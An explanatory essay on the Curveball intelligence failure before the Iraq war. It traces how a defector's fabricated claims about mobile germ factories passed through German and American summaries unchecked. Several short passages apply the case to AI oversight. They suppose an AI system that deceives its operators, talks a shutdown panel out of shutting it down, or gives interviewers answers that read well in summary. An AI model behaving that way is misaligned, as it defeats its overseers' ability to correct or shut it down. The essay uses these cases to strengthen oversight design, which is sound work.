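# The Curveball case: relying on a source the deciders could not question

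## Who was Curveball, and why does his case matter to AI oversight?

Curveball was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence officers that he had helped to build germ-weapon factories on trucks. His story was false, but it became the main support for the American claim, before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, that Iraq had biological weapons. No American questioned him in person until a year after the invasion, because the German service that held him refused access. A US presidential commission, the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission, later investigated the failure. In *Case Study* (2005), the commission ranked the mobile factories as one of the two most alarming judgments in the main prewar assessment, and found that this judgment rested almost exclusively on Curveball.

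Some accounts overstate Curveball's role by making him the cause of the war. CBS News' *Iraqi defector "Curve Ball" speaks out* (2011) blamed the whole intelligence failure on him, but American agencies also wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and stockpiling chemical weapons. The nuclear error came mainly from a misreading of some aluminium tubes and the chemical error from ambiguous imagery, and Curveball had no part in either.

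### The story he told

Curveball's account had a real history behind it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with some of it. The government hid the programme's true nature from United Nations inspectors until 1995. As early as 1992, an inspector had speculated that Iraq might be producing biological agents in vehicles, and UN teams had searched for such trucks and found none. The inspectors left at the end of 1998. A year later, when American intelligence had almost no sources inside the country, Curveball, an engineer, turned up and said he had worked on such trucks.

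Accounts differ on how Curveball reached Germany. The Los Angeles Times interviewed about thirty current and former officials and other experts for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), which reported that he flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa. He asked for asylum and told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison or worse at home. In *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Prados (2007) also has him arriving in Munich. Curveball himself told CBS News that he came by train from Belgium, waited at Cologne cathedral for a smuggler who was to take him to England, and was caught by the police without papers. Only his word supports that version. Either way, he ended up in a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where his story changed from embezzlement to weapons.

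Curveball said that Iraq's Military Industrial Commission hired him out of Baghdad University in 1994. He said that from 1995 he worked for Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who had headed Iraq's bacterial weapons work, and designed equipment for trucks that could grow germs, under cover of a government scheme for cleaning crop seed. He also said that in 1997 he helped assemble one such unit at Djerf al-Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses ten miles south-east of Baghdad, where by his account vehicles drove into a building at one end and out at the other. He sketched diagrams, gave dimensions and temperature ranges, named more than a dozen colleagues and helped the Germans build a scale model of the site.

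The fullest official summary of Curveball's claims is in *ISG Investigation of Iraq’s Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the invasion. He claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units across six locations, that three of the units had begun to produce agent, and that one ran on rails. He told the Germans that he had visited only Djerf al-Nadaf and knew of the other sites second-hand.

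Curveball's story included a 1998 accident at Djerf al-Nadaf that had killed twelve workers. American officials understood that he had been present. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had only "heard rumors of an accident", that he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to see anyone else make them, and that he could not name the microbe the trucks were meant for. The two sides also disagree about his supposed rank. *CURVEBALL Background* (Jacoby, 2005), a memorandum by the director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, described a man who claimed to be a project manager with intimate knowledge of the programme, while the German supervisor of the case spoke of someone who tested equipment.

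The German version dates from after the war, when the service had good reason to distance itself from a lie it had passed on. It also conflicts with what happened in May 2000, when the Germans let an American doctor take a sample of Curveball's blood to look for signs that the accident had exposed him to a germ. The test would have made no sense if he had claimed only to have heard a rumour of the accident. The American understanding of his claim therefore seems more accurate, though the claim itself was worthless.

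### The agencies that handled it

Officers from the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned Curveball. To the Americans, the BND was a liaison service, a foreign agency that shares its reports but keeps control of its sources. The BND passed what it learned to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Defense HUMINT turned the German material into almost a hundred reports and sent them to the American intelligence agencies. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they had thought of themselves as a conduit, with no duty to check who Curveball was or whether he could know what he claimed.

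Two groups at the CIA dealt with the reports. Officers in the Directorate of Operations recruit and handle human sources, while analysts in the Directorate of Intelligence judge what the reports are worth and write assessments for the government. The analysts who mattered in this case worked in WINPAC, the CIA's centre for intelligence on weapons and arms control. They came to believe Curveball firmly, while several operations officers came to suspect that he was making things up.

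The most authoritative statement of the analysts' view was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. In earlier estimates the agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in this one they stated with "high confidence" that it had them. The WMD Commission attributed the change largely to Curveball. Congress received the estimate days before it voted to authorise the use of force.

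These are the main dates, as the WMD Commission and the Los Angeles Times give them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | Curveball arrives in Germany and applies for asylum |
| January 2000 | The BND begins to question him, and Defense HUMINT begins to send out reports |
| May 2000 | An American doctor sees him once, for the blood test |
| September 2001 | The BND finishes its questioning |
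| October 2002 | US agencies state in the NIE that Iraq has biological weapons |
| 5 February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell describes the mobile factories to the UN Security Council |
| March 2003 | The invasion of Iraq begins |
| October 2003 | WINPAC analysts working in Iraq report that his account is "all false" |
| March 2004 | The BND lets a CIA officer question him |
| May 2004 | The CIA declares that he appears to be a fabricator, and the agencies recall his reports |

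The last step in the table is a recall, in which an agency formally withdraws reports it has already sent out. This recall came fourteen months after the invasion.

### What was true of him

Curveball was a chemical engineer who had worked at the Chemical Engineering and Design Center in Baghdad. Staff there had designed production lines for Al Hakam, a central plant in Iraq's old germ-weapon programme, as well as machinery for cleaning seed. The Iraq Survey Group established that he had had access to both kinds of work. It also learned that the designers of the seed machinery had considered a truck-mounted version before they settled on fixed plants. The Los Angeles Times suggested that he might have heard about those trucks and turned them into a weapons system in his account. This is a guess, but a good one, because it would explain why so many of the names and places in his story were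 real.

Curveball's account of his own role was false. Investigators found his personnel file in Baghdad after the war. He had finished last in his engineering class, not first as he had claimed, and had been a junior trainee. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. Relatives told investigators that he had spent long periods abroad between then and 1999, and travel records confirmed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

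It is less certain when he was last at Djerf al-Nadaf. He told CBS News that he had worked there for four months and left in 1994. After questioning him in 2004, the CIA was certain only that he had had no direct access to the site after May 1997, according to an agency memorandum declassified in 2017. Even the later date is enough to discredit him, because he said the truck unit was assembled in July 1997 and the accident happened a year after that.

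In *Biological Warfare* (2004), the germ-weapons section of its final report, the Iraq Survey Group said it had found no evidence that Iraq had possessed or was developing germ-production systems on road vehicles or railway wagons. The group listed nearly ninety people with some possible link to the story and questioned more than sixty of them, none of whom supported the claim. It also found no suitable equipment and no supporting documents. Two trailers that troops had captured in 2003, which the CIA at first took for mobile germ factories, were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

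The search was incomplete. Looters had destroyed one of the six sites, new staff at others knew nothing of the years in question, and some of the engineers seemed evasive to their questioners. The group therefore wrote that it could not confirm a mobile programme, not that none had existed. But it also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its germ weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had given up the wider programme by 1996, and it found no sign of a new one. If Iraq did have seven secret mobile factories, they would have had to leave no trace in any of the evidence the group examined.

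### Why he lied

Curveball's real name stayed secret until CBS News broadcast it in November 2007. As late as 2005, a BND analyst told reporters that Curveball was convinced of his own story. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made it up. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," and adding that he and his sons were proud of it. In March of that year he told CBS News that he had planned the deception for a long time after his escape from Iraq. He agreed that the story was untrue, but when the interviewer pressed him for the rest, he answered, "Tell the truth is not for me," and left.

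CIA officials had concluded years earlier that he wanted permanent asylum. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations before the war, still held that view after watching the 2011 interview. He thought Curveball had probably since come to believe that his motive was to bring down Saddam Hussein. The timing supports Drumheller's view. Curveball told the weapons story only after he had applied for asylum, at a refugee centre full of Iraqis competing for the same visas, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, once Germany had granted him asylum. If he had been trying to bring down Saddam, he would have had little reason to stop then. By 2011 he had good reason to present himself as a liberator, because he had stood for the Iraqi parliament the year before and lost badly. He could have had both motives, but only the wish for asylum is supported by evidence other than his own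 word.

It is still unclear whether anyone helped him make up his story. He told CBS News that he had invented it himself, then hinted that someone had assisted him. The CIA's 2004 memorandum did not rule out coaching. The WMD Commission reported that investigators had looked for a link to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that supplied other false defectors, and found none.

### The question for AI oversight

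In AI oversight, a firewall is a rule that the people who decide what happens to an AI system do not talk with it. Suppose a panel must decide whether to shut down a system that may have deceived its operators. Under a firewall, interviewers question the system, and the panel relies on evidence from them and other investigators. The rule exists because a system that argues well and has learned what persuades people might talk the panel out of a shutdown that the facts justify.

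A similar barrier separated Curveball from the Americans who read his reports, though the BND had imposed it against their wishes. He could not charm them or plead with them, but they believed him because his story was persuasive on paper and they could not ask follow-up questions and see him fail to answer. The WMD Commission faulted the intelligence agencies for relying so heavily on one source to whom they had no direct access, and for not making clear to policymakers how much depended on him. A shutdown panel could face the same problem. The rule that shields it from a system's persuasion also keeps it from seeing hesitations and contradictions that might reveal a lie, unless the interviewers notice and report them. A deceptive system would then only need to give the interviewers answers that read well in a summary.

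## How did his words get from a German interview room to Washington?

Curveball's account passed through three offices before it reached the CIA. The BND questioned him and wrote summaries in German, a Defense HUMINT base in Munich put the summaries into English, and Defense HUMINT's headquarters in Virginia sent them out as reports. When WINPAC analysts read about the trucks, they were reading an American summary of a German summary of interviews held mostly in Arabic.

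### The interviews

According to the Los Angeles Times, the BND assigned two case officers to Curveball, along with a team of chemists, biologists and other experts. They usually spoke to him in Arabic through a translator, but he sometimes answered in English, and over the months he began to learn and use German. A senior BND officer said that case officers like to talk to a source directly, and blamed the "big mix" of languages for some of the later confusion.

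An interview in a mix of languages is most likely to lose small distinctions, such as whether Curveball had seen something or only heard about it, and whether he had run a project or tested its equipment. Much of the later dispute about him concerns these distinctions. A speaker who is still learning German can blur them without meaning to, and a listener can easily misunderstand. It is not known which of his claims, if any, were distorted at this stage.

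The people in the room could also watch him. BND officials remembered a charming and clearly intelligent man who was eager to please at first. As the questions became harder, he grew moody, his memory began to fail, and he confused places and dates. News of his behaviour reached the CIA by a separate route. By early 2001 its operations officers were receiving messages that the Germans found him "out of control" and could not locate him. The WMD Commission noted in *Case Study* that WINPAC's analysts saw these messages but the CIA did not share them with analysts at other agencies. Those analysts had only the reports of what he had said.

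### The German summaries

The BND sent its allies summaries of the interviews, written in German, rather than transcripts. The summaries went to the American base in Munich and to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Prados records that the Germans denied the CIA the original transcripts, which the agency was still requesting in January 2003.

A transcript would have included the questions. If an interviewer had suggested a detail and Curveball had agreed to it, a summary could present it as something he had volunteered. If he had given one date in March and another in June, the writer of the summary might have kept only the likelier one. Such choices make a report easier to read but remove evidence that a sceptical reader would want.

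In one known case, the summaries left out a detail of what Curveball had said the trucks could make. Lord Butler, who led a British review of prewar intelligence in 2004, told the Los Angeles Times by e-mail that "incomplete reporting" by the BND had misled the British on this point. They had assumed that the trucks could produce weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores, but Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry. MI6 learned this after the war, when its officers were able to question him.

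The omission mattered because slurry does not keep as long as dried agent, so it is poorly suited to stockpiling. Trucks that made slurry would have given Iraq what intelligence officers call a break-out capacity, the ability to start making germ weapons at short notice, but would not have shown that Iraq already had a stockpile. The Butler review, quoted in the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry on the country's part in the war, concluded that if MI6 had had direct access to Curveball from 2000, the main evidence that Iraq held recently produced stocks would not have existed. According to the review, it was still reasonable for British assessments to have mentioned reports that Iraq was seeking mobile facilities.

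The British example shows that some of the damage occurred before any American handled the material. But its importance is limited because Curveball had also invented the slurry. A complete summary would have told London accurately what he had said, but his claim would still have been false, though less exaggerated.

### From Munich to the CIA

American officers at a base in Munich known as Munich House gave Curveball his codename, from a series in which "ball" stood for weapons. Their agency's files listed him as a "blue" source, meaning one whom Americans could not interview. The officers translated the German summaries into English and then wrote summaries of their own. When Curveball had spoken English in interviews, his words were translated into German and then back into English before an American analyst read them.

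The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reported in July 2004 that the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the prewar intelligence on Iraq, had found that this process caused misunderstandings. It is unclear whether analysts saw the problem at the time, because the CIA blacked out much of the committee's text on Curveball. But according to Prados, at least one CIA manager, Margaret Henoch, whose group in the Directorate of Operations dealt with Germany, feared before the war that the agency was using third-hand information in which names were rendered incorrectly.

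Munich House sent its summaries to Defense HUMINT's headquarters in Clarendon, Virginia, which issued them to the other agencies. The Los Angeles Times put the number of reports that went to WINPAC at 95, the WMD Commission wrote of almost 100, and the Senate committee received 112. All three figures work out to about one report a week from January 2000 to September 2001. Readers risked mistaking this steady run of reports for confirmation, even though they all came from the same source. The commission warned of the same risk in discussing the president's daily intelligence briefing.

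The CIA's WINPAC called in other specialists and an independent laboratory to help judge his claims, and satellites photographed the sites he had named. CIA artists turned his crude sketches into detailed drawings of the trucks. A former senior CIA official described analysts poring over artists' pictures based on the descriptions of "a guy we couldn't talk to". An artist working from a rough sketch has to decide where each tank and pipe goes, so the finished drawing contains details the source never gave and looks more certain than the sketch.

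The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) reported that Powell showed the Security Council drawings of the mobile laboratories, based mainly on Curveball's account. A congressional aide who worked on intelligence saw that Powell had drawings but no photographs, and concluded that the case was weak.

WINPAC's analysts also added figures. In October 2001 they warned that Iraq's mobile plants gave it a greater capability than it had before the Gulf War. They had received no new intelligence on Iraq's germ weapons, but had calculated the most that seven plants could produce in six months of nonstop operation. Curveball claimed to have seen only one of the plants.

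### What he said and what officials said in his name

In 2005 five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had repeatedly exaggerated Curveball's claims. The table compares their account with American statements that relied on him.

| Subject | What BND officials later said he had told them | What American officials said |
|---|---|---|
| The sites | He had visited one, Djerf al-Nadaf, and knew of the others second-hand | President Bush said in February 2003 that "first-hand witnesses" had described at least seven mobile factories |
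| The accident | He had heard rumours of it | Powell told the Security Council that an "eyewitness" had been "at the site"; by his chief of staff's account, CIA officials had told Powell that the source was injured there |
| His job | He had tested equipment | The Defense Intelligence Agency called him a project manager |
| The germs | He had never seen anyone produce them and could not name the microbe | Powell spoke of an "eye-witness account" of mobile production facilities |

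The German version calls for caution because the officials who gave it spoke anonymously, after the failure had become public, and the WMD Commission had not interviewed them. One of them recalled being shocked by Powell's speech, but in December 2002 the BND had agreed that the Americans could use the information publicly if they protected the source. According to a CIA message from the following weeks, the Germans would not contradict the information as long as nobody attributed it to them.

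The officials said they had told the Americans that they could not verify Curveball's account. A cable of 27 January 2003 from the CIA's own station in Germany confirms this, reporting that the BND had "not been able to verify his reporting". The officials also said that Curveball had never claimed to have witnessed the things that American officials said he had witnessed. This second claim is less well supported, and the evidence for it differs from one row of the table to the next.

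The Germans are probably right about the sites. Curveball said he worked at Djerf al-Nadaf, and he had no obvious reason to have toured the others. The Curveball reports that the Senate committee received described seven units, so Bush did not invent that number, but he added the claim that witnesses had seen them. He may have been counting other informants, but the three whom the agencies treated as support for Curveball had each supplied only one report on mobile facilities.

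The Germans are probably wrong about the accident, since the blood test of May 2000 suggests that Curveball had claimed to be there. The injury is more doubtful. Powell's chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, mentioned it in his account of the CIA's briefings, but the WMD Commission wrote only that Curveball claimed to have been present.

He may have exaggerated his rank himself. The newspaper reported that he told BND officers he had led a team that fitted out the trucks, which is closer to the American version than to the German one. He had falsely claimed a higher place in his engineering class than he earned.

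David Kay, the American who led the search for weapons in Iraq in 2003, had read the file and agreed with the Germans about the biological agents. He said that Curveball had not been in charge of the trucks or of production and had never seen anyone make an agent. The German officials gave conflicting accounts of the machines. One said that Curveball could not say whether they worked, while the supervisor of the case said that Curveball had tested the equipment and that it worked.

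### The December 2003 paper

A Defense HUMINT paper supported the German version nearly two years before the BND officials gave their interviews. In the autumn of 2003, the Senate committee's staff asked for an assessment of Curveball's reliability. According to the Los Angeles Times, the officer who had been responsible for collecting and reporting his information replied in December that Curveball was not a biological weapons expert and had never said his project was making germ agents.

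This contradicted what Defense HUMINT had told the other agencies for years, and the committee asked for an explanation. In January 2004 the service sent a correction, in which it said that the paper had contained several errors and that Curveball, as project manager, had known the mobile programme in intimate detail. The officer later told the committee that he had misread some of the reports on the case.

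The first version of the paper does not fit the earlier record either. According to *Case Study*, the Defense HUMINT reports included a claim that one mobile unit had begun to make agent as early as 1997. Still, the timing gives some grounds to suspect that the officer told the truth the first time and that his superiors made him take it back. Two months earlier, WINPAC analysts working in Iraq had concluded that the whole account was false, and their own agency was resisting them.

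British records support the same conclusion. In April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the British government's main intelligence assessments, described the new source's information, saying that Iraq had reportedly begun production in mobile centres and that one site had made 20 to 30 tonnes of material in four months. The British received their summaries directly from the BND, so an American mistranslation cannot explain what they read. The claim that the trucks had produced germs was almost certainly in the German summaries from the start.

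Curveball most likely said that others had produced germs, but did not claim to have watched them do it. This would fit the British and American records of the time and Kay's reading of the file. It would also explain how an officer who knew the case could write that Curveball had never said germs were produced. The officer may have confused what Curveball had witnessed with what he had reported.

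If this is right, the main thing lost on the way to Washington was how Curveball supposedly knew what he reported. His story did include the seven units and the production of germs. But American officials then presented second-hand claims as eyewitness accounts, which made them much more persuasive.

Summaries of interviews with an AI system could lose the same information. Suppose the interviewers write that the system "reported" altering a log. A shutdown panel would need to know whether the system had a record of the change, had worked it out from the log afterwards, or had only agreed when an interviewer suggested it.

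### Why nobody in the chain checked him

Defense HUMINT based its claim to be only a "conduit" on the view that validating a source was entirely the analysts' job, as its officials told the WMD Commission. If the analysts found the information credible, in the service's view, they had validated the source. Defense HUMINT officials had already told the Senate committee much the same thing. Prados suggests that WINPAC took a similar position, treating a source as sound if his information matched other material.

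This view has some merit. The BND handled Curveball and would not let the Americans meet him, and a service that cannot meet a source has few ways to test him. The commission accepted that validation is particularly difficult without direct access. Analysts also know far more than a liaison officer about fermenters and Iraq's earlier weapons work.

It nevertheless rejected the argument. *Case Study* explains that analysts can judge whether an account is consistent and technically plausible, and whether someone with the access the source claims could have known it, but they cannot establish from the reports whether he really had that access. The officers who handle sources are responsible for checking this, and should also check his motives, his reliability and whether a hostile service controls him. The CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely tries to do this even for sources it cannot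 meet. The Senate committee called Defense HUMINT's position a "serious lapse", and the commission agreed.

The commission's argument seems right, and Curveball's case illustrates it. He was a trained engineer who had worked in the right building and knew real names and places, so he could tell a story that experts on germ weapons found plausible. The weak point in his story was his employment history, and technical analysis would not have revealed that.

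"Conduit" was also a poor description of Defense HUMINT's role, because its officers translated and condensed the German text, and both tasks require judgement. They had to choose English words that made clear whether Curveball had seen something or heard about it. A mistake in either task could change what a report meant, although the Senate committee described the service's role as "largely administrative".

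Germ-weapons analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency noticed problems with Curveball's information. The Los Angeles Times reported that their evaluation found it apparently "of major significance" despite "reporting inconsistencies". When Senate staff later asked the Defense HUMINT officer in charge of the reports about the evaluation, he did not remember it and could not say whether anyone had raised the concerns.

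Defense HUMINT was also unreceptive when another agency tried to check Curveball. On 11 February 2003, six days after Powell's speech, CIA operations officers wrote to the service that they were worried nobody had vetted him. According to *Case Study*, the head of the Defense HUMINT division that received the message forwarded it to a subordinate, adding that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The official who replied complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks" and did not "have a clue" how the information had come from the Germans, then mistakenly sent the reply, meant only for colleagues, to the CIA. The division chief, at least, seems to have trusted a source his service had never tried to check.

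## Why did German intelligence refuse to let Americans question him?

The BND told the Americans that Curveball disliked them, would refuse to talk to them, and spoke no English. He did speak some English, and it is doubtful that he disliked Americans. Officials and journalists have since proposed other reasons. The best supported is that intelligence services seldom give other services access to their sources, though the BND may also have had particular reasons to be nervous about this one.

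### The reasons the BND gave

A Defense HUMINT official told the WMD Commission that when his service pressed for access to Curveball, the Germans replied that he disliked Americans and would not speak to them. The Los Angeles Times reported a stronger version, in which he had said he hated them, but no American heard him say either thing before the war.

After the invasion, CIA investigators visited his parents in Baghdad and mentioned that he was said to dislike Americans. According to David Kay, who led the weapons search at the time, his mother looked shocked and replied, "He loves Americans." She showed them his bedroom, which was full of posters of American rock stars, and said he had hoped to go to America. This is weak evidence, because a teenager's posters reveal little about a man in his thirties, and a mother in an occupied city had reason to be polite to American officials. But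 Curveball talked to a CIA officer when the BND allowed it in March 2004, and he gave an interview to American television in 2011.

The claim may have started with one of Curveball's German handlers. Bob Drogin, who co-wrote the newspaper's investigation, published a book on the case in 2007. According to a 2011 summary by the writer Hans Kundnani, the handler resented American intelligence and told his superiors that Curveball was anti-American. This gave them an excuse to refuse the Defense Intelligence Agency's request for an interview in 2000. If Drogin is right, the handler may have been more hostile to the Americans than Curveball was.

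The BND told American officials several times that a meeting was impossible, partly because Curveball spoke no English. But he had applied for asylum in a mixture of Arabic and halting English, and he sometimes spoke English with BND interviewers. Even if he had spoken none, the Americans could have used an Arabic translator, as the BND usually did.

By late 2002 the BND was giving different reasons. The American doctor who had taken Curveball's blood in 2000 asked for direct access around that time and learned it was not possible. In an e-mail quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that the Germans "were having major handling issues with him" and were still trying to establish whether he was who he said he was. By 2001 Curveball was indeed refusing to meet his handlers for days and then for weeks, but these problems cannot explain the refusals of early 2000, when he was eager to please.

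### "Red" and "blue" sources

The Defense Intelligence Agency labeled Curveball "blue", meaning that Americans could not interview him. Iraqi sources they could interview were "red". Curveball was blue from the time the agency learned of him in January 2000, because the BND did not allow it direct contact with him, as its director, Jacoby, later recorded.

The colour described the Americans' access to a source, not his reliability, but access affected how well they could judge him. One former official of the agency, who had helped to question about fifty Iraqi émigrés in Germany before the war, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "adept at feeding us what we wanted to hear" and that most of what they said was "garbage". American officers in Germany therefore had experience with Iraqi asylum seekers who exaggerated, but they could not use it to question the one whose reports mattered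 most.

Those fifty interviews also show that Germany had no general rule against Americans questioning Iraqi refugees. The BND may have treated Curveball differently because he seemed so valuable, or because he had become its own source rather than one refugee among hundreds.

The information in the label did not reach the people who most needed it. The WMD Commission noted in *Case Study* that the October 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies considered credible, but left out that they had never gained direct access to him.

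### The one American who met him

The BND made only one exception before the war. In May 2000 it allowed a blood test, which the Americans hoped would help them check Curveball's story of the accident. Antibodies could show whether he had been exposed to anthrax or another unusual germ, or vaccinated against one. The doctor who took the sample was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA's Directorate of Operations, where he advised on biological weapons.

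The BND maintained that Curveball would not meet Americans, so its officers introduced the doctor as a German. The doctor was the only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the invasion, but he was not fluent in German, so he kept silent and could not ask any questions.

The doctor could still watch and listen. He was surprised to hear Curveball speak "excellent English" to others in the room, because the BND had told the Americans that he spoke none. He told a colleague that Curveball was "very emotional, very excitable". Although it was early morning, Curveball smelled of liquor and looked hungover. The doctor was most troubled that Curveball had drunk heavily the night before despite knowing about the appointment.

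The blood test neither supported nor disproved the accident story. One hangover is not enough to tell whether Curveball had a drinking problem, and BND officials later denied that he did.

The doctor's discovery that Curveball spoke English is more useful, because it showed that the BND had told its ally something untrue. The BND's officers let Curveball chat in English in front of a man they knew to be American, so the claim that he spoke none looks more like a convenient excuse that someone had passed along than a planned deception. But the discovery should have made the Americans question the other reason the BND had given them.

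The doctor also talked with the German case officer responsible for questioning Curveball. The doctor later told Senate staff that the case officer had "fallen in love with his asset" and believed the story completely, but stressed that this was only his opinion. If the doctor was right, the case officer had a motive to keep sceptical strangers away from Curveball. Interviewers who spend months with an AI system could become attached to it in the same way, and a shutdown panel that relied on their reports might not notice.

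### What the Americans asked for in 2002 and 2003

The next request with a known date came more than two years later, around the time the agencies were finishing the National Intelligence Estimate. James Pavitt, who ran the Directorate of Operations, wanted access to Curveball to improve the CIA's confidence in him. Pavitt's office asked Tyler Drumheller, the head of European operations, to raise it with the Germans.

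Drumheller called the BND's station chief at the German embassy in Washington, and they met for lunch at a seafood restaurant in Georgetown. The newspaper dates the call to September 2002, and *Case Study* places the lunch in late September or early October. The German said the BND would not let the CIA see Curveball. He added that talking to Curveball would be "a waste of time" because, by Drumheller's account, Curveball was unstable and probably a fabricator.

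According to the Los Angeles Times, the BND accepted a compromise that autumn that let CIA analysts send written questions but still not interview Curveball. The public record does not show what they asked or whether he ever answered. The WMD Commission's detailed narrative of these months does not mention the arrangement.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the questions produced little. *Case Study* gives the dates of the six Curveball reports that the CIA issued through its own channels, separately from Defense HUMINT. Five came out in 2000, after WINPAC analysts had met BND officials, and the sixth followed the March 2004 interview. Defense HUMINT had stopped issuing reports from him the year before. If Curveball did answer the CIA's questions in late 2002, the answers seem never to have become a report that other agencies could read.

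In April 2003 someone in Germany showed Curveball photographs of captured trailers that the CIA mistook for germ factories. He said that he had not worked on those vehicles but that some of the equipment resembled components he had installed at Djerf al-Nadaf. A liar could easily respond to such photographs, because he needed only to find a likeness. No American was present to ask him what each part did or how it connected to the next.

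A shutdown panel behind a firewall might well use written questions too. They would give it more control than a summary does, if it received the exact answers and could quickly ask follow-up questions. Nobody has shown that the CIA's arrangement offered either.

On 18 December 2002 the CIA again asked the BND to let Americans question Curveball. CIA officials had seen signs that the president or another senior figure would soon give a speech on Iraq's weapons. Drumheller's division sent the request to the CIA's station in Germany that afternoon, stressing its importance and saying that the US government wanted to use Curveball's information publicly.

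The BND answered on 20 December. It refused direct access to Curveball but agreed to public use of his claims, "with the expectation of source protection". The station's cable contained a letter from August Hanning, the president of the BND, to George Tenet, the CIA's director. According to Prados, Hanning repeated the refusal and wrote that Curveball refused to go public himself. The US government could therefore present Curveball's claims publicly, though no American had yet tested them by interviewing him.

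The CIA next tried to get the transcripts of Curveball's interviews. American agencies had been receiving his reports for three years when, on Friday 24 January 2003, the CIA told its station to obtain the "actual questions asked of, and response given by, Curveball" about Iraq's germ weapons. It wanted them by the close of business on Monday because it had learned that President Bush planned to refer to the information in a speech to the United Nations on 29 January.

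On the Monday, the station replied that it was still trying to get the transcripts and warned that nobody had been able to verify his reporting. Bush described the mobile laboratories in his State of the Union address the next day. As far as the public record shows, the BND did not hand over the transcripts before the war.

Another opportunity to question Curveball came up just before Powell's speech on 5 February. On 3 February, Drumheller's division told an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that the BND was about to see Curveball "for more questions". The CIA had asked the Germans to hold the meeting sooner, but they had said they could not. The division added that it was not certain where Curveball was.

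The Senate committee criticised Defense HUMINT for failing to demand an interview with Curveball. The WMD Commission thought it unrealistic to expect one service to "demand" access to another's source, but argued that the leaders of American intelligence should have pressed harder and sooner.

The commission seems right on both points. Defense HUMINT could not force the BND to agree. Tenet's personal involvement did eventually help, though he intervened only in late November 2003 and by then could tell the Germans that CIA officers in Baghdad were finding serious discrepancies. The head of the BND agreed the following month.

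### The reasons others have proposed

Intelligence services guard their sources because sharing a source puts him in more danger and means losing control of him. A former CIA operations officer told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA would have done the same: "We would never let them see one of ours." CIA officers also warned in February 2003 that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him.

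Two further facts support this explanation. MI6 could not question Curveball before the war either, and reasons that concerned only Americans, such as his supposed hatred of them, do not explain that. And when the BND's president agreed in December 2003, nine months after the invasion, to give the CIA access to him, several senior operations officers threatened to resign, according to *Case Study*. CIA investigators had already found by then that Curveball was lying. The officers' resistance suggests that they were defending a principle, though they may also have been defending their own work on the case.

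The poor relationship between the two services may have made the refusal easier. Officials on both sides acknowledged friction dating from the Cold War, when the BND complained that the Americans treated it as a second-class agency. The friction is well documented, but no one has produced evidence that it decided this case, and the BND still gave the Americans enough material for almost a hundred reports.

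Drogin has offered a more specific explanation, that the BND feared what Curveball might reveal about German companies. In *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007), he told Harper's that Curveball described trucks fitted with German-made equipment, and that this was one reason the Germans were nervous about the story and never let the Americans talk to Curveball directly.

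Kundnani, drawing on Drogin's book, writes that German companies had already been caught up in scandals over chemical weapons in Libya and Iraq. The German press had called the Libyan affair "Auschwitz in the sand". Ernst Uhrlau, who oversaw intelligence for Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and later ran the BND, panicked at the prospect of another scandal.

This explanation fits the timing, because Curveball talked about the equipment early on, when the BND first refused access. It would also explain why the BND shared summaries but didn't let Americans question him. An American interviewer could have asked who made and sold each tank, but the BND could leave those details out of a summary. Drogin said that UN inspectors who searched Djerf al-Nadaf in February 2003 did find three trailers filled with German equipment, though they were ordinary trailers and had nothing to do with germs.

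But the evidence that these worries led to the refusal comes from Drogin's reporting, and neither the BND nor the chancellery has confirmed the connection in any public document. It is also unclear whether the German summaries omitted the manufacturers' names. The explanation is therefore well-informed conjecture, and Drogin called it only one reason among others.

Fear of embarrassment is a likelier motive for the later refusals than for the first. By Drumheller's account, the German at the lunch said that the BND would publicly deny its doubts about Curveball to avoid embarrassment. The same fear could also have led the BND to refuse access to him. It had much less to lose in early 2000 than in the autumn of 2002, when it had spent twenty months questioning Curveball and had passed his story to its allies. By then, an American interviewer might have shown that the BND had relied on a liar.

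The German government's opposition to the war could also have contributed to the later refusals. Joschka Fischer, then foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Germany could not withhold possible evidence of Iraqi weapons from a NATO ally but did not want to help anyone use unproven material as propaganda for a war. Kundnani infers that the Germans feared that sharing Curveball would strengthen the case for invasion. This fear cannot have been the original reason, because the BND first refused access in 2000, before Bush was president. It also fits badly with the reply of December 2002, which let the Americans quote Curveball in public.

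The BND probably first refused out of a habit of guarding its sources, and perhaps also because it worried about the German equipment. By 2002 it had more reasons to keep refusing, because Curveball had become difficult to manage and the agency had its reputation to protect.

### The German defence

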